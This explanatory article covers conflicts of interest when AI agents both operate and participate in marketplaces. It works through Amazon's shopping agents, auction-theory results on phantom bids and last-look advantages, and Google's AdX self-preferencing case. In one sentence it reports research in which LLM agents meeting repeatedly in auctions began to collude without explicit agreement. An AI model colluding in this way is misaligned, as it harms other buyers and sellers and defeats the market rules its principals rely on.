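# Conflicts of interest when AI agents both run and participate in marketplaces

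## What it means to run a market and take part in it

A marketplace brings buyers and sellers together under rules that somebody has to set and apply. The operator often has a stake in the trades too, because it sells its own goods there or advises, buys or bids for one of the customers. Auctioneers and brokers faced this conflict of interest long before computers existed. It now concerns artificial intelligence (AI) because companies have begun to use AI systems both to run markets, by ranking offers and picking winners, and to take part in them, by shopping, bidding or bargaining for somebody.

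One company can do several of these jobs, as Amazon does. It sets the rules of its online store, decides who may sell there and orders the search results, and it also sells there itself. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Regaining 1P Unit Share* puts independent sellers' share of units sold at 60% in the first quarter of 2026, which leaves 40% for Amazon. Amazon also offers customers an AI agent, a program that uses a large language model (LLM, the technology behind chatbots) to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

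### Amazon's shopping agent

In April 2025, Amazon began testing Buy for Me, which buys products that Amazon does not sell. As Amazon described it at launch, a customer who searches for a brand may see extra products in a separate part of the results, headed "Shop brand sites directly". The customer picks one, taps a button, and confirms the address, shipping fees and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. The software then completes the checkout on the brand's website, and the brand handles delivery and returns. Brands can decline to take part. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) puts the wider programme at more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, with tens of millions eligible for Buy for Me.

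In May 2026, Amazon replaced Rufus, its earlier shopping chatbot, with Alexa for Shopping, which it designed to draw on a customer's purchases, browsing and conversations with Alexa devices at home. Alexa for Shopping answers questions typed into the main search bar, compares products and fills carts, and it now includes a Buy for Me button. More than 400 million customers used it in the year to October 2026, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). The latest addition is shopping by text message, at first by invitation in the United States, according to *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* (Tate, 2026).

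How much the agent decides depends on the feature. With Buy for Me, the customer picks the item. A price alert can lead to an automatic purchase, but only of a product the customer named. Scheduled Actions leave more to the software. In Amazon's example, a customer can ask for healthy children's snacks every month, and the agent researches the products and puts its selection in the cart for the customer to review and pay for. Alexa for Shopping does both what Guo and colleagues call assistance, where software draws up a shortlist, and what they call delegation, where it selects the product, even if the customer still approves the purchase.

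Amazon has a financial stake in these selections. Advertisers can pay to appear in the agent's conversations, and Amazon Ads tells them in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) that their existing campaigns qualify automatically. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) object that users are not told how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising affect its recommendations. Their complaint is about an incentive and a lack of disclosure, and they offer no measurements showing that the agent's advice is biased.

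### Who is who in a market

The operator of a market is whoever sets and applies its rules, which determine who may enter, how offers rank, who wins and at what price. A participant is anyone who buys, sells or bids in the market, directly or through an agent. A principal is the person or company an agent acts for. When Alexa for Shopping fills a cart from Amazon's store, Amazon is the operator and the customer is the principal.

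An affiliate is a participant that the operator owns, represents or earns more profit from than it does from others. Amazon's retail business is an affiliate because Amazon owns it. An independent seller that buys a lot of advertising may also be one, since Amazon earns more from it. All other participants are outsiders.

An operator has a dual role when it also participates in its own market or acts as the agent of a participant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with one another, treats a platform that introduces its own agents as just another participant, because it covers interactions between agents, not market failure. Here, that simplification would leave out the main difficulty, which is that one of the participants also writes the rules.

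Marketplace operators that also take part in trading differ in whose interests they represent. In the simplest case, the operator trades for itself, as Amazon does when its retail business competes with outside sellers for the same customers. Amazon already uses AI on the operating side, in recommendations and product overviews. An LLM agent that ran an auction and also bid in it for its owner would be a purer example, but this is still hypothetical outside the laboratory.

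Other operators act for one side of the trade. Alexa for Shopping acts for buyers. Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+ act for advertisers by setting their bids and allocating their budgets in advertising auctions, although *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the advertising products do not yet use LLM-based agents. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that MIT researchers compare this type of agent to rented bowling shoes, which are convenient and suit the premises but belong to the bowling alley. The alternative is an agent that customers bring with them and can take to other shops. The operator's agent has advantages, including access to features and data that a customer's own agent lacks.

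An operator may also act for both sides. Amazon gives sellers their own agent, Seller Assistant. Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*, writes that it can now watch competitors' prices around the clock and adjust the seller's prices within limits the seller sets. The buyer and seller in a sale may therefore both rely on software from the company that runs the store. The buyer's and seller's tools are separate products, and Amazon does not describe them as bargaining with each other. A single agent that represented both sides and settled the terms would go further, but it remains hypothetical as a commercial service. In Anthropic's experiment Project Deal, however, the company's Claude models bargained for both buyers and sellers.

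### How markets pick winners and set prices

Suppose three companies want the same advertising slot, which is worth $90 to one, $60 to another and $30 to the third. In a sealed auction, each submits one bid without seeing the others' bids.

Under second-price rules, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of $90, $60 and $30, the winner pays $60. A company's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best to bid exactly what the slot is worth to it. If it bids less, it may lose the slot at a price it would have been willing to pay, and if it bids more, it may pay more than the slot is worth.

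Under first-price rules the winner pays its own bid. A company that values the slot at $90 would now gain nothing by winning with a bid of $90, so bidders bid less than their value, by an amount that depends on what they expect their rivals to bid. Suppose each company knows only that a rival's value is between $0 and $120, with every amount equally likely. If all three reason the same way, the best bid is two-thirds of one's own value, or $60 for the $90 company. Each rival then has a 75% chance of bidding less than $60, so the company has a 56% chance of beating both and gains an average of 56% of $30, or about $16.90. A bid of $70 would win more often (77% of the time) but earn only $20 per win, or $15.30 on average. A bid of $50 would earn $40 per win but win only 39% of the time, or $15.60 on average. With bids of $60, $40 and $20, the seller again receives $60. Under these assumptions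 the two formats bring in the same revenue on average, though not in every sale.

Each auction format makes different information valuable. In the first-price auction, a bidder would pay to know the best rival bid. An operator that also bids may have the right to see that bid before deciding whether to beat it, which traders call a last look. In the second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid but cannot check it, so an auctioneer who invented a bid of $85 (a phantom bid) would collect $85 instead of $60.

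In an ascending auction, the auctioneer openly raises the price until only one bidder remains. Here that happens at about $60, when the second company drops out. Any of these auctions can have a reserve price, the lowest price at which the item will sell. In the second-price auction, a reserve of $70 raises the winner's payment from $60 to $70, while a reserve of $100 leaves the slot unsold.

Most online shopping involves no auction for the product itself. The operator gives each offer a score and lists the offers in that order. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated job market, AI-Work, with a scoring rule simple enough to write down. LLM agents bid for short jobs, and the platform, which represents the clients, scores each bid as

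score = reputation^(1 − w) × (bid ÷ budget)^(−w)

where reputation runs from 0 to 1 and w, the weight on price, is normally 0.4. A worker with a reputation of 0.8 who asks for the whole budget scores 0.87. A worker with a reputation of 0.6 who asks for half the budget scores 0.97 and ranks higher. If the platform lowers w to 0.2, the order reverses, with scores of 0.84 and 0.76. Both weights are defensible, and an operator with a favourite could pick whichever suits it.

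Matching applies to markets where each side cares whom it gets, such as those for jobs or school places. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that free negotiation between agents need not lead to a stable or efficient outcome, and that societies have designed matching procedures for this reason. AI-Work uses the best known, the Gale–Shapley procedure. Each job is offered first to the worker it ranks highest. Workers provisionally keep the jobs they like best, up to a limit, and release the others, which are then offered to the next worker on their lists. The process ends when every job is either held by a worker or has no workers left to try. The result is stable, meaning that no job and worker would both prefer each other to what they have. If several stable results are possible, the procedure produces the one that is best for the side making the offers. Chiu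 and colleagues give that role to the jobs, on the grounds that real platforms typically put the client's satisfaction first. An operator can therefore favour one side of a market by choosing which side makes the offers, while still following its published rules.

### Conflict, conduct and error

An operator has a conflict of interest when it gains from its affiliate's success and has the means to help it, even if it never does. Self-preferencing and steering, by contrast, are conduct. Self-preferencing means treating an affiliate better than an outsider whose offer is equally good by the market's stated criteria. Steering means directing a buyer towards an offer because it pays the adviser or operator more. Amazon's business model is enough to show that it has a conflict of interest, but an accusation of self-preferencing needs evidence about particular rankings or recommendations.

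Collusion is a different problem, in which participants coordinate with one another and the operator may be one of the victims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites research in which LLM agents that met repeatedly in an auction began to collude without explicit agreement.

Buyers can also lose out when nobody favours a particular seller. In a theoretical model by Guo and colleagues, some customers choose a premium product over a cheap one when a shop displays only those two. An AI assistant then recommends the two products that are best for them, the premium one and a mid-range one. Seeing these side by side makes the price difference stand out, and some of these customers switch to the mid-range product. They lose more in quality than they save, even though the premium product is still listed and now costs less than before. Because this can happen when the assistant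 ranks products correctly, a bad outcome for the buyer is weak evidence that the operator acted in bad faith.

AI adds another possible cause, an unintended bias in the model. An LLM might favour whichever product comes first in a list, or a brand that appeared often in its training data. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites several studies that found systematic biases in the choices of AI shopping agents, which varied between models. If Amazon sold its retail business, it would lose a motive to favour that business, but the model would still be biased. Retraining the model would address the bias but not the motive. The two causes can also combine, since a company that discovers a bias in its own favour has little reason to remove it. The bias may also come from another company's model, as Buy for Me launched on both Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Genasci Smith and colleagues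 therefore want a legal duty of loyalty to cover both the developer that trains a model and the deployer that offers it to users.

### When the operator is an AI agent

An auditor can read and dispute a weight in AI-Work's scoring rule. Many conventional platforms already rank with learned systems that are much harder to inspect, and an LLM that picks a winner from written descriptions may apply no fixed formula at all. Chiu and colleagues tried such a selector as a variant of their market. Without stated criteria, it is hard to tell whether two offers were equally good, and therefore hard to establish self-preferencing.

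An AI operator can also hold private information about both buyers and sellers. Alexa for Shopping has a record of what a customer has bought and the price at which the customer has asked it to buy. Seller Assistant keeps a lasting record of each seller's pricing patterns, stock cycles and growth goals. Westmoreland writes that Amazon never shares this seller data outside the company, but that statement does not cover what other parts of Amazon may do with it.

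Users see less when an agent shops for them than when they search for themselves. Someone who distrusts the first search result can scroll down to the others, but a cart filled by an agent contains only what the agent selected. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that the customer may not see the options the agent passed over or how it reached its decision.

An operator can use four powers to help an affiliate. Most field evidence of their use comes from conventional platforms, such as advertising exchanges and search engines, while the evidence about AI agents comes mainly from experiments.

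1. Setting prices and winners. The operator of an auction works out who has won and what they owe, and it usually sets the reserve price.
2. Ranking. The operator decides which offers a buyer sees first or, with a shopping agent, which one goes into the cart.
3. Admitting participants. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's general-purpose agent, from its site. Constantin reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts a month later that he expected Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use there. Whatever the reasons for the block, it kept out a rival to Amazon's own agent.
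4. Seeing private information. The operator sees bids, sales and price limits that participants hide from one another, and it decides how much of this to reveal. When AI-Work published the winning prices of the previous round, the agents undercut one another persistently and spent less time on training.

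## How an auctioneer that also bids can bend an auction

An auctioneer can add a phantom bid without any bidder noticing. Suppose the sealed bids in a second-price auction are $10 and $6, and the auctioneer invents one of $9.99. The winner pays $9.99 instead of $6, just as if someone else had really bid that much, and the loser learns only that $6 was not enough.

Human auctioneers have long had opportunities to manipulate auctions, and some have taken them. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) reports that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake "chandelier" bids to suggest higher demand. A Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price sales admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. In 2017, the trade press reported that some online advertising auction platforms raised their price floors after the bids came in.

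### Which auctions keep a greedy auctioneer honest

To work out when an auctioneer gains from cheating, Akbarpour and Li model one who deals with each bidder privately. Bidders know only what passed between them and the auctioneer, whether they won, and what they owe. The auctioneer may break the announced rules only if everything each bidder sees is also what an honest auctioneer would have done for some set of values held by that bidder's rivals. An auction is credible if no such hidden deviation earns the auctioneer more, on average, than following the rules.

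Akbarpour and Li apply this test to optimal auctions, meaning those that bring in the most revenue on average among all the auctions that bidders would willingly join. They prove that an optimal auction can have any two of these properties but never all three:

- Static: each bidder submits a single sealed bid.
- Strategy-proof: bidding one's true value is best, whatever the others do.
- Credible: the auctioneer cannot gain by cheating in ways that no single bidder could notice.

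This trilemma rests on several assumptions. Bidders know what the item is worth to them, and their values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which must satisfy a technical condition called regularity. Only the winner pays. The auctioneer wants only revenue, an assumption that fails when the auctioneer also bids.

The second-price auction is static and strategy-proof, and these virtues make it vulnerable to a dishonest auctioneer. Truthful bidding is best only if the winner's price depends on rivals' bids, so an auctioneer who holds all the sealed bids can misstate those bids to the winner.

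A first-price auction prevents this manipulation, since winners pay their own bids and would notice any other charge. The auctioneer could still hand the item to a lower bidder, but that would bring in less money, so the auctioneer earns the most by being honest. But bidders do best to bid less than their true values, so the auction is not strategy-proof.

The ascending auction is strategy-proof, because a bidder need only stay in until the price reaches the item's value to them. It is not static, because bidders respond as the price rises. It is credible even though an auctioneer taking bids by telephone can easily invent a rival, because the last real bidder might quit if the auctioneer did so.

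Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the second-last bidder drops out at 0.6. The auctioneer can sell at 0.6 or use phantom bids to push the price to 0.7. The remaining bidder's value lies between 0.6 and 1, so there is a 75% chance of a sale at 0.7, and average revenue falls to 0.525. If the second-last bidder instead drops out at 0.3, pushing the price to 0.5 would succeed 71% of the time and raise average revenue from 0.3 to 0.357. The revenue-maximising reserve price here is 0.5, and an auctioneer who has already set it gains nothing from phantom bids above it. Akbarpour and Li stress that the ascending auction is credible only because its reserve is optimal. With a lower reserve, the auctioneer would use phantom bids to raise the price to the optimal level.

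Reputation might also restrain an auctioneer where the same bidders return often enough to study the statistics for signs of cheating, as in online advertising, but it is a weaker restraint in a one-off sale of radio spectrum. Bidders might also expose a false bid by comparing their own bids. In a second-price auction this works only if all of them take part, because the auctioneer can attribute the false bid to anyone who stays silent.

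### Giving the auctioneer a bidder of its own

An affiliate makes the phantom bid easier to defend. Once the operator has seen the $10 bid, its affiliate can submit a real bid of $9.99. If the outsiders later compare their bids, they will find a real bidder who will confirm the $9.99.

The first-price auction was safe from a revenue-seeking auctioneer, but it now fails too. Suppose one outsider values the item at v and one affiliate values it at w. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

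Start with an honest auction, in which each side tries to maximise its own profit. If the affiliate bids half its value, an outsider who bids b wins whenever w/2 is below b, which has probability 2b (for b up to 1/2). The outsider's expected profit is (v − b) × 2b, which is highest at b = v/2. The affiliate reasons the same way, so both bid half their value. The results follow:

- Each side wins half the time, by symmetry.
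- The seller receives half the higher value. The higher of two such values averages 2/3, so revenue averages 1/3.
- The item always goes to whoever values it more, so total surplus (the item's value to its new owner) averages 2/3.
- Subtracting the seller's 1/3 leaves 1/3 for the bidders, or 1/6 each.

If the affiliate gets a last look, it sees the outsider's bid b and matches it whenever w is at least b, with ties going to the affiliate. The outsider now wins with probability b instead of 2b, so its expected profit is (v − b) × b. The outsider's best bid is still v/2, because its chance of winning has halved at every possible bid.

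- The outsider wins when w is below v/2, which happens with probability v/2. Since v averages 1/2, the outsider wins a quarter of the time.
- The seller receives v/2 whoever wins, so revenue averages 1/4.
- For a given b, the affiliate earns w − b whenever w exceeds b, which averages (1 − b)²/2. Since b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2, the overall average is 7/24, up from 1/6.
- The outsider earns v/2 with probability v/2, or v²/4, which averages 1/12, down from 1/6.
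- These add up to 1/4 + 7/24 + 1/12 = 5/8, so total surplus has fallen by 1/24.

For example, suppose an outsider with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4. In an honest auction, an affiliate with a value of 0.5 would bid 0.25 and lose. With last look, it wins by paying 0.4, even though the item is worth more to the outsider. An affiliate with a value of 0.9 would win either way, but last look lets it pay 0.4 instead of 0.45.

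Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2020), in *Auctions with Leaks About Early Bids*, solve a more general version in which the first bid leaks with probability p. The seller's revenue is 1/3 − p/12 and the second bidder's profit is 1/6 + p/8. When a leak is certain, these formulas give the figures above. They also tested the theory on people in a laboratory. First bidders did not systematically change their bids as leaks became more likely, and second bidders who saw the first bid mostly won only when winning was profitable. As predicted, leaks raised the second bidder's profit and lowered the first bidder's profit, the seller's revenue and overall efficiency.

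Leaks also seem to be common outside the laboratory. Ivanov and Nesterov (2019), cited by Fischer and colleagues, estimated from bidding patterns that leaks occurred in 16% of more than 600,000 Russian procurement auctions. Those cases presumably involved corruption among people, whereas Google's advertising exchange had a last look built into its software.

### Why the affiliate changes the incentive

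Giving a single favoured bidder a last look lowers the seller's revenue, so an auctioneer that wanted only revenue would not offer it. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel, 2026) proves this for first-price auctions in which some bidders can respond faster than others. If the auctioneer reveals the best early bid, a lone fast bidder will match it and pay no more, but without that information the bidder has to guess and will sometimes bid higher.

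When the operator owns the fast bidder, whatever the affiliate pays stays within the company, so the company chooses between an item worth w to it and the outsider's payment of b. It prefers to keep the item whenever w exceeds b. An affiliate that honestly bids half its value wins only when w exceeds 2b. Last look lets the company also keep the item when w is between b and 2b. In the example, this raises the combined profit of seller and affiliate from 1/2 to 13/24.

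Choi (2009), in *A Rent Extraction Theory of Right of First Refusal*, finds the same pattern in contracts that let one buyer match any outside offer. The contract raises the joint profit of the seller and the favoured buyer at the outside buyer's expense, whether or not the outside buyer knows about the contract. In the example above, the outsider loses 1/12 and the company gains 1/24. The other 1/24 is lost because the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

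*Preferred Suppliers in Auction Markets* (Burguet and Perry, 2008) extends the result from a single outsider to procurement with any number of rival suppliers, provided that the distribution of costs meets certain conditions. The favoured supplier gains and every competitor loses. The auctioneer's motive may also be a bribe rather than common ownership. *Bribery and Favoritism by Auctioneers in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Burguet and Perry, 2007) models an auctioneer who can take a bribe in return for letting a bidder revise its bid.

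The auction's format matters. *On the Right-of-First-Refusal* (Bikhchandani, Lippman and Ryan, 2005) shows that in a second-price auction where bidders' values are private, the favoured buyer's gain from a right to match equals the seller's loss. A company that owned both the seller and the favoured buyer would gain nothing from the right itself. It would do better to use what it knows to push up the price. Fischer and colleagues also analyse this case, in which an informed bidder who does not want the item bids just below the rival and so sets the price the rival pays. An outsider who knows that this will always happen does best to bid v/2 instead of v. Every average then matches the first-price auction with last look, including the outsider's 1/12 and the seller's 1/4. Switching between these two formats would therefore not protect an outsider from an affiliate that sees every bid.

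But a leak does not prove that the auctioneer has an affiliate. Mazorra and colleagues show that with two or more fast bidders, even an auctioneer that wants only revenue will leak. Fast bidders who learn of a high early bid have to beat both that bid and one another, so they bid more. Each fast bidder still earns more and wins more often than the slower bidders do. The auctioneer would earn at least as much by committing to keep the bids sealed, but without a binding commitment it has an incentive to leak once the bids are in.

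### An affiliate that never sees the bids

Hiding the outsider's bid from the affiliate may not be enough. If the company cares only about combined profit, it can tell its affiliate to bid its full value w instead of half. The affiliate then wins whenever w exceeds b, as it did with last look. The outsider faces the same odds, so it again does best to bid v/2. Combined profit is still 13/24, but all of it now appears in the auction's accounts. The company can do this without breaking any rule or leaking any bid. Managers who answer only for the affiliate's profit would have no reason to bid this way.

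The ascending auction is open to a similar tactic. An honest affiliate drops out when the price reaches its own value, w. By staying in longer, it can make an outsider pay more, but it risks having to buy the item itself. If that happens, the company loses no money on the purchase, because it pays itself, but it gives up the sale to the outsider. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the company earns most if the affiliate stays in until (1 + w)/2. An affiliate with a value of 0.4 would stay until 0.7. An outsider with a value of 0.9 then pays 0.7 instead of 0.4, and an outsider with a value of 0.6 misses out on an item they would have won in an honest auction.

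The table compares the averages. Honest first-price and honest ascending auctions give the same figures.

| | Honest auction | First-price with last look | Ascending, affiliate overbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's chance of winning | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Outsider's profit | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| Affiliate's profit | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.125 |
| Seller and affiliate combined | 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.583 |
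| Total surplus | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Overbidding hurts the outsider more than last look does, but it also lowers the affiliate's own profit, so an investigator who looked only for an unusually profitable affiliate would miss it.

### Operators with their own reasons to prefer an outcome

Akbarpour and Li's definition of credibility allows the auctioneer to have any goal, but their theorems assume that it seeks revenue. Later work comes closer to the case of an auctioneer that also bids by giving the auctioneer a private stake in who wins.

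Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*, study blockchains, shared ledgers on which a "block producer" chooses which users' transactions to process next. Users bid for inclusion by offering fees, but the producer may also trade for itself. If a user's large trade moves the price on an automated exchange, for instance, the producer can profit by inserting its own trade immediately afterwards. Bahrani and colleagues prove that when producers have private stakes like this, no mechanism that ever charges users a fee can make both honest bidding best for users and following the rules best for the producer. Some mechanisms can do both when producers care only about fees.

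Users who guess that the block producer wants their transaction for its own purposes can bid less than the transaction is worth to them and expect the producer to include it anyway. Bids on a blockchain are commonly public, unlike the private telephone calls in Akbarpour and Li's model, so publishing bids does not by itself remove the problem.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) keeps the private calls but gives the seller a cost that only she knows, such as what the item is worth to her if she keeps it. For a company with a dual role, the affiliate's value w is a cost of this kind, because the company gives it up by selling to an outsider. The best reserve price now depends on the hidden cost, so bidders cannot tell whether the reserve they hear is the best one.

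Their example has two bidders, each of whom values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a seller whose cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with zero cost should announce a reserve of 1, and high-value bidders then bid 5/3. A seller with a cost of 0.7 should announce a reserve of 2. If the seller's cost is zero and the first bidder has offered 5/3, the seller will receive 5/3 under the rules, whatever the second bidder does. If she instead tells the second bidder that the reserve is 2, she has an even chance of selling at 2 and can otherwise accept the first bid, which raises her average revenue from 1.67 to 1.83. The lie looks honest to the second bidder, because a seller with a cost of 0.7 would announce the same reserve.

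In their main model, where costs and values can lie anywhere in a range, Banchio and colleagues prove that the seller can profitably cheat in every optimal first-price auction, whatever her cost and whatever the bids (except in cases with zero probability). If an earlier bid beats the reserve, she raises the reserve for the last bidder. If none does, she lowers it slightly. Lowering it is profitable because the last bidder still believes there are rivals and bids against them, so a high reserve does less to raise the bid but still risks losing the sale. Bidders who understand this will bid less from the start, leaving the seller worse off than if she could bind herself to the rules.

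Banchio and colleagues show that no static auction can be both optimal and credible when the seller has a hidden cost. Publicly announcing the reserve would fix this for the first-price auction, because the seller could no longer quote different reserves to different bidders. An ascending auction can be both optimal and credible without an announcement. A seller who has a bid from one bidder does best to ask the next bidder to beat it and then return to the first, which is how an ascending auction already works.

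The ascending auction's credibility is limited comfort to an outsider bidding against an affiliate. In the evenly spread example, the optimal reserve for a seller whose own value is w is (1 + w)/2, exactly the price up to which the overbidding affiliate stayed in. The auction is credible here because its rules already let the company charge its most profitable price, so its credibility does not imply equal treatment.

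The safest auction format depends on what the operator knows and wants. Theorists reach different conclusions about the descending, or Dutch, auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) examines which formats remove the seller's incentive to enter fake bidders. According to Banchio and colleagues, it finds that the Dutch auction is the only optimal format that passes the strongest version of this test. But Banchio and colleagues find that the Dutch auction may fail when the seller has a hidden cost, because she can quietly lower the reserve for the last bidder once the others have declined.

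### Markets with shared capacity

The trilemma also applies to markets that sell many units of a service at once. In *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026) consider a personal AI agent that runs on a phone and buys computing services from the building its user has just entered. An "integrator" bundles the building's sensors, local computers and cloud connection into a package, and a marketplace operator sells capacity in that package to agents. One company may do both jobs, and Lovén and colleagues think the credibility problem is most acute when it does.

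Their theorem covers markets in which customers compete for shared capacity, such as two customers who could each use 10 units of a link that carries only 15. (A polymatroid is a mathematical description of such overlapping limits.) In this setting, no static sealed-bid mechanism can maximise revenue, make truthful bidding best and be credible at once. As with the $9.99 bid, the operator can exaggerate a rival's bid. When two customers want the same capacity, truthful bidding requires each one's price to depend on the other's bid, and only the operator sees both. If the customers did not share capacity, the operator could quote each of them a fixed price and would have no rival bid to exaggerate.

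The theorem shows that an operator can gain by cheating, but not how much. Lovén and colleagues calculated the gains in simulated markets. The small price adjustment used in their proof raised the operator's revenue by at most 0.02% of the total value the market created, while phantom bids raised it by 0.9% to 2.2%. Neither reduced that total value, so the harm was a transfer from customers to the operator. The calculations assumed rational bidders and used no language models.

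Lovén and colleagues propose two repairs. One is to publish the bids or have participants commit to them cryptographically. The other is to separate the operator from the payments, so that it earns nothing from a higher price. This second repair is fragile because any ownership stake, however small, brings back the motive to cheat. It also doesn't stop the integrator from manipulating supply. If the integrator receives a share of what customers pay, it can profit by understating its capacity, which makes the service look scarcer than it is.

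## How Google's advertising exchange favoured Google's own tools

Google's display advertising business is the best-documented case of a company running auctions in which its own tools took part. It used conventional auction software, not LLM agents, but that software applied Google's rules automatically and on a very large scale.

In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia held that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising markets. In September 2025, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising tools. Texas and several companies have made further allegations in their own lawsuits.

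### From page load to advertisement

When someone opens a news article, the publisher (the owner of the site) has a fraction of a second to sell the advertising space on the page. The sale usually runs as follows:

1. The page contacts the publisher's ad server, the software that decides which advertisement fills each space. Google's is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP). If no advertiser has bought the space directly, the ad server looks for offers from exchanges.
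2. An exchange auctions the space. Google's exchange, AdX, sends a description of the space and the visitor to advertisers' buying tools.
3. Each buying tool chooses an advertiser and a bid. Google has two such tools, Google Ads (formerly AdWords), which smaller advertisers use, and Display & Video 360 (DV360), which serves large advertisers and agencies.
4. The exchange returns its best offer to the ad server, which compares it with any others and displays the winning advertisement.

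DFP served publishers, who want high prices, while Google Ads and DV360 served advertisers, who want low ones. Google's exchange, AdX, connected the two sides and kept about 20% of each sale it handled. Through DFP, Google also ran the contest among exchanges, in which AdX competed against rivals. Google earned an exchange fee only when a sale went through AdX.

Ari Paparo, a former Google executive quoted in PPC Land's (2026) account of the European decision, did not think it was ethically complicated for Google to change its search advertising auction to raise revenue, because Google owns the space beside its search results. In display advertising, however, both the buyer and the seller were supposed to be Google's clients.

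Publishers could not easily leave Google. It held 91% of the market for publisher ad servers, and a publisher that left DFP lost access to live bids from AdX, the main route to advertisers who used Google Ads. Brinkema ruled that Google had unlawfully tied DFP and AdX together.

The Commission also objected to the link between Google Ads and AdX. It found that Google Ads avoided competing exchanges and bid mainly on AdX, according to a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. PPC Land (2026) reports that Teads, an advertising technology company that sued Google in August 2026, alleges that about 90% of Google Ads demand goes only to AdX. Teads calculates that rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more impressions (single displays of an advertisement) between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid on all exchanges as its competitors do.

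### Going first, then going last

Ad servers used to offer ad space to exchanges one at a time, in an order based on the average price each had paid in the past. This arrangement, known as the waterfall, missed good bids. An advertiser on an exchange with a low average might be eager to reach a particular visitor, but could not bid if an exchange higher in the order had already taken the space.

Under First Look, DFP gave AdX the first chance to buy each ad space, at a price based on what the other exchanges usually paid. Suppose a rival exchange has paid $2 on average, but one of its advertisers would pay $4 for this visitor. AdX has one bidder, who is willing to pay $2.50. Leaving fees aside, AdX's bidder gets the space for $2. The rival's advertiser never gets to bid, and the publisher misses an offer that might have been worth twice as much.

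AdX could also take the most valuable ad spaces and leave the rest to its rivals. That would tend to lower the rivals' average prices, and so lower the price AdX had to beat next time.

The underlying technology, dynamic allocation, was useful. Before Google bought DoubleClick in 2008, DoubleClick promoted it as a way for publishers to test advertisements they had sold directly against live offers from an exchange. But DFP extended this live competition to only one exchange.

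Publishers responded with header bidding, which uses code on the page to collect live bids from several exchanges before DFP makes its choice. The publisher entered the best bid in DFP as the price to beat. DFP then passed that price to AdX, which gave AdX a "last look". SCL's *European Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising* recounts the Commission's finding that DFP told AdX the value of the best rival bid in advance.

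Suppose the best offer from header bidding is $3, and two AdX bidders offer $5 and $2. AdX ran second-price auctions at the time, so without information about the rival offer, its auction would close at $2. The publisher would receive $1.60 after the 20% fee, so the rival exchange would win the space with its $3 offer.

With Last Look, AdX can use the rival's offer as a reserve price. The AdX bidder who offered $5 pays just over $3.75, of which AdX keeps about $0.75 as its fee and the publisher receives just over $3. The rival exchange loses a sale it would have won without Last Look.

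The publisher loses potential revenue, even though it receives about $3 either way. The winning advertiser was willing to pay $5, but AdX knew the lowest price that would win. If AdX's bidders had needed to beat an unknown offer in a first-price auction, some would have bid more than $3.75. The two-bidder model of last look predicts the same kind of loss. Publishers also stood to lose over time if rival exchanges won too few sales to put pressure on AdX to lower its fee.

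Both authorities condemned these practices. Brinkema wrote that Last Look had "entrenched Google's monopoly power" and harmed publishers and the competitive process. According to Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google’s ad tech monopoly*, the Commission found that First Look and Last Look let AdX observe or react to rival bids in ways its competitors could not.

### A fee that moved with the competition

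With Last Look, AdX could see the price it had to beat, but its 20% fee could still leave its offer too low. Around 2015, Google introduced dynamic revenue sharing, which solved this by varying the fee from sale to sale.

A document from Google's litigation files gives the limits on AdX's share of each sale for a publisher that had agreed to an overall fee of 20%. In the first version, AdX could take between 0% and 20%. From December 2016 it could take up to 40%, with the aim of keeping the average at 20%. The higher limit let AdX cut its fee where it faced a strong rival and recover the money by charging more on sales where it did not.

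Suppose an advertiser on AdX will pay $3.50 for each of two spaces. A rival exchange offers the publisher $3 for the first space and $2 for the second. With a fixed fee of 20%, AdX can pass on only $2.80 per space to the publisher. It loses the first space and wins the second, so the publisher receives $5.80 in total and AdX earns $0.70.

With a variable fee, AdX takes 14% on the first space, which leaves the publisher $3.01 and beats the rival by a cent. On the second space it takes 26%, which leaves the publisher $2.59, still more than the rival's $2. AdX's average fee is 20%, as agreed. But its earnings double to $1.40, the publisher's total falls to $5.60, and the rival sells nothing.

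Dynamic revenue sharing is suspect because of where the information behind it came from. A rival exchange could also have cut its fee, but it could not see the offer it had to beat. Competition authorities normally welcome price cuts, and a publisher gains when an exchange lowers its fee to win a sale. The Commission describes the practice in its decision, and it also featured in the evidence at the US trial.

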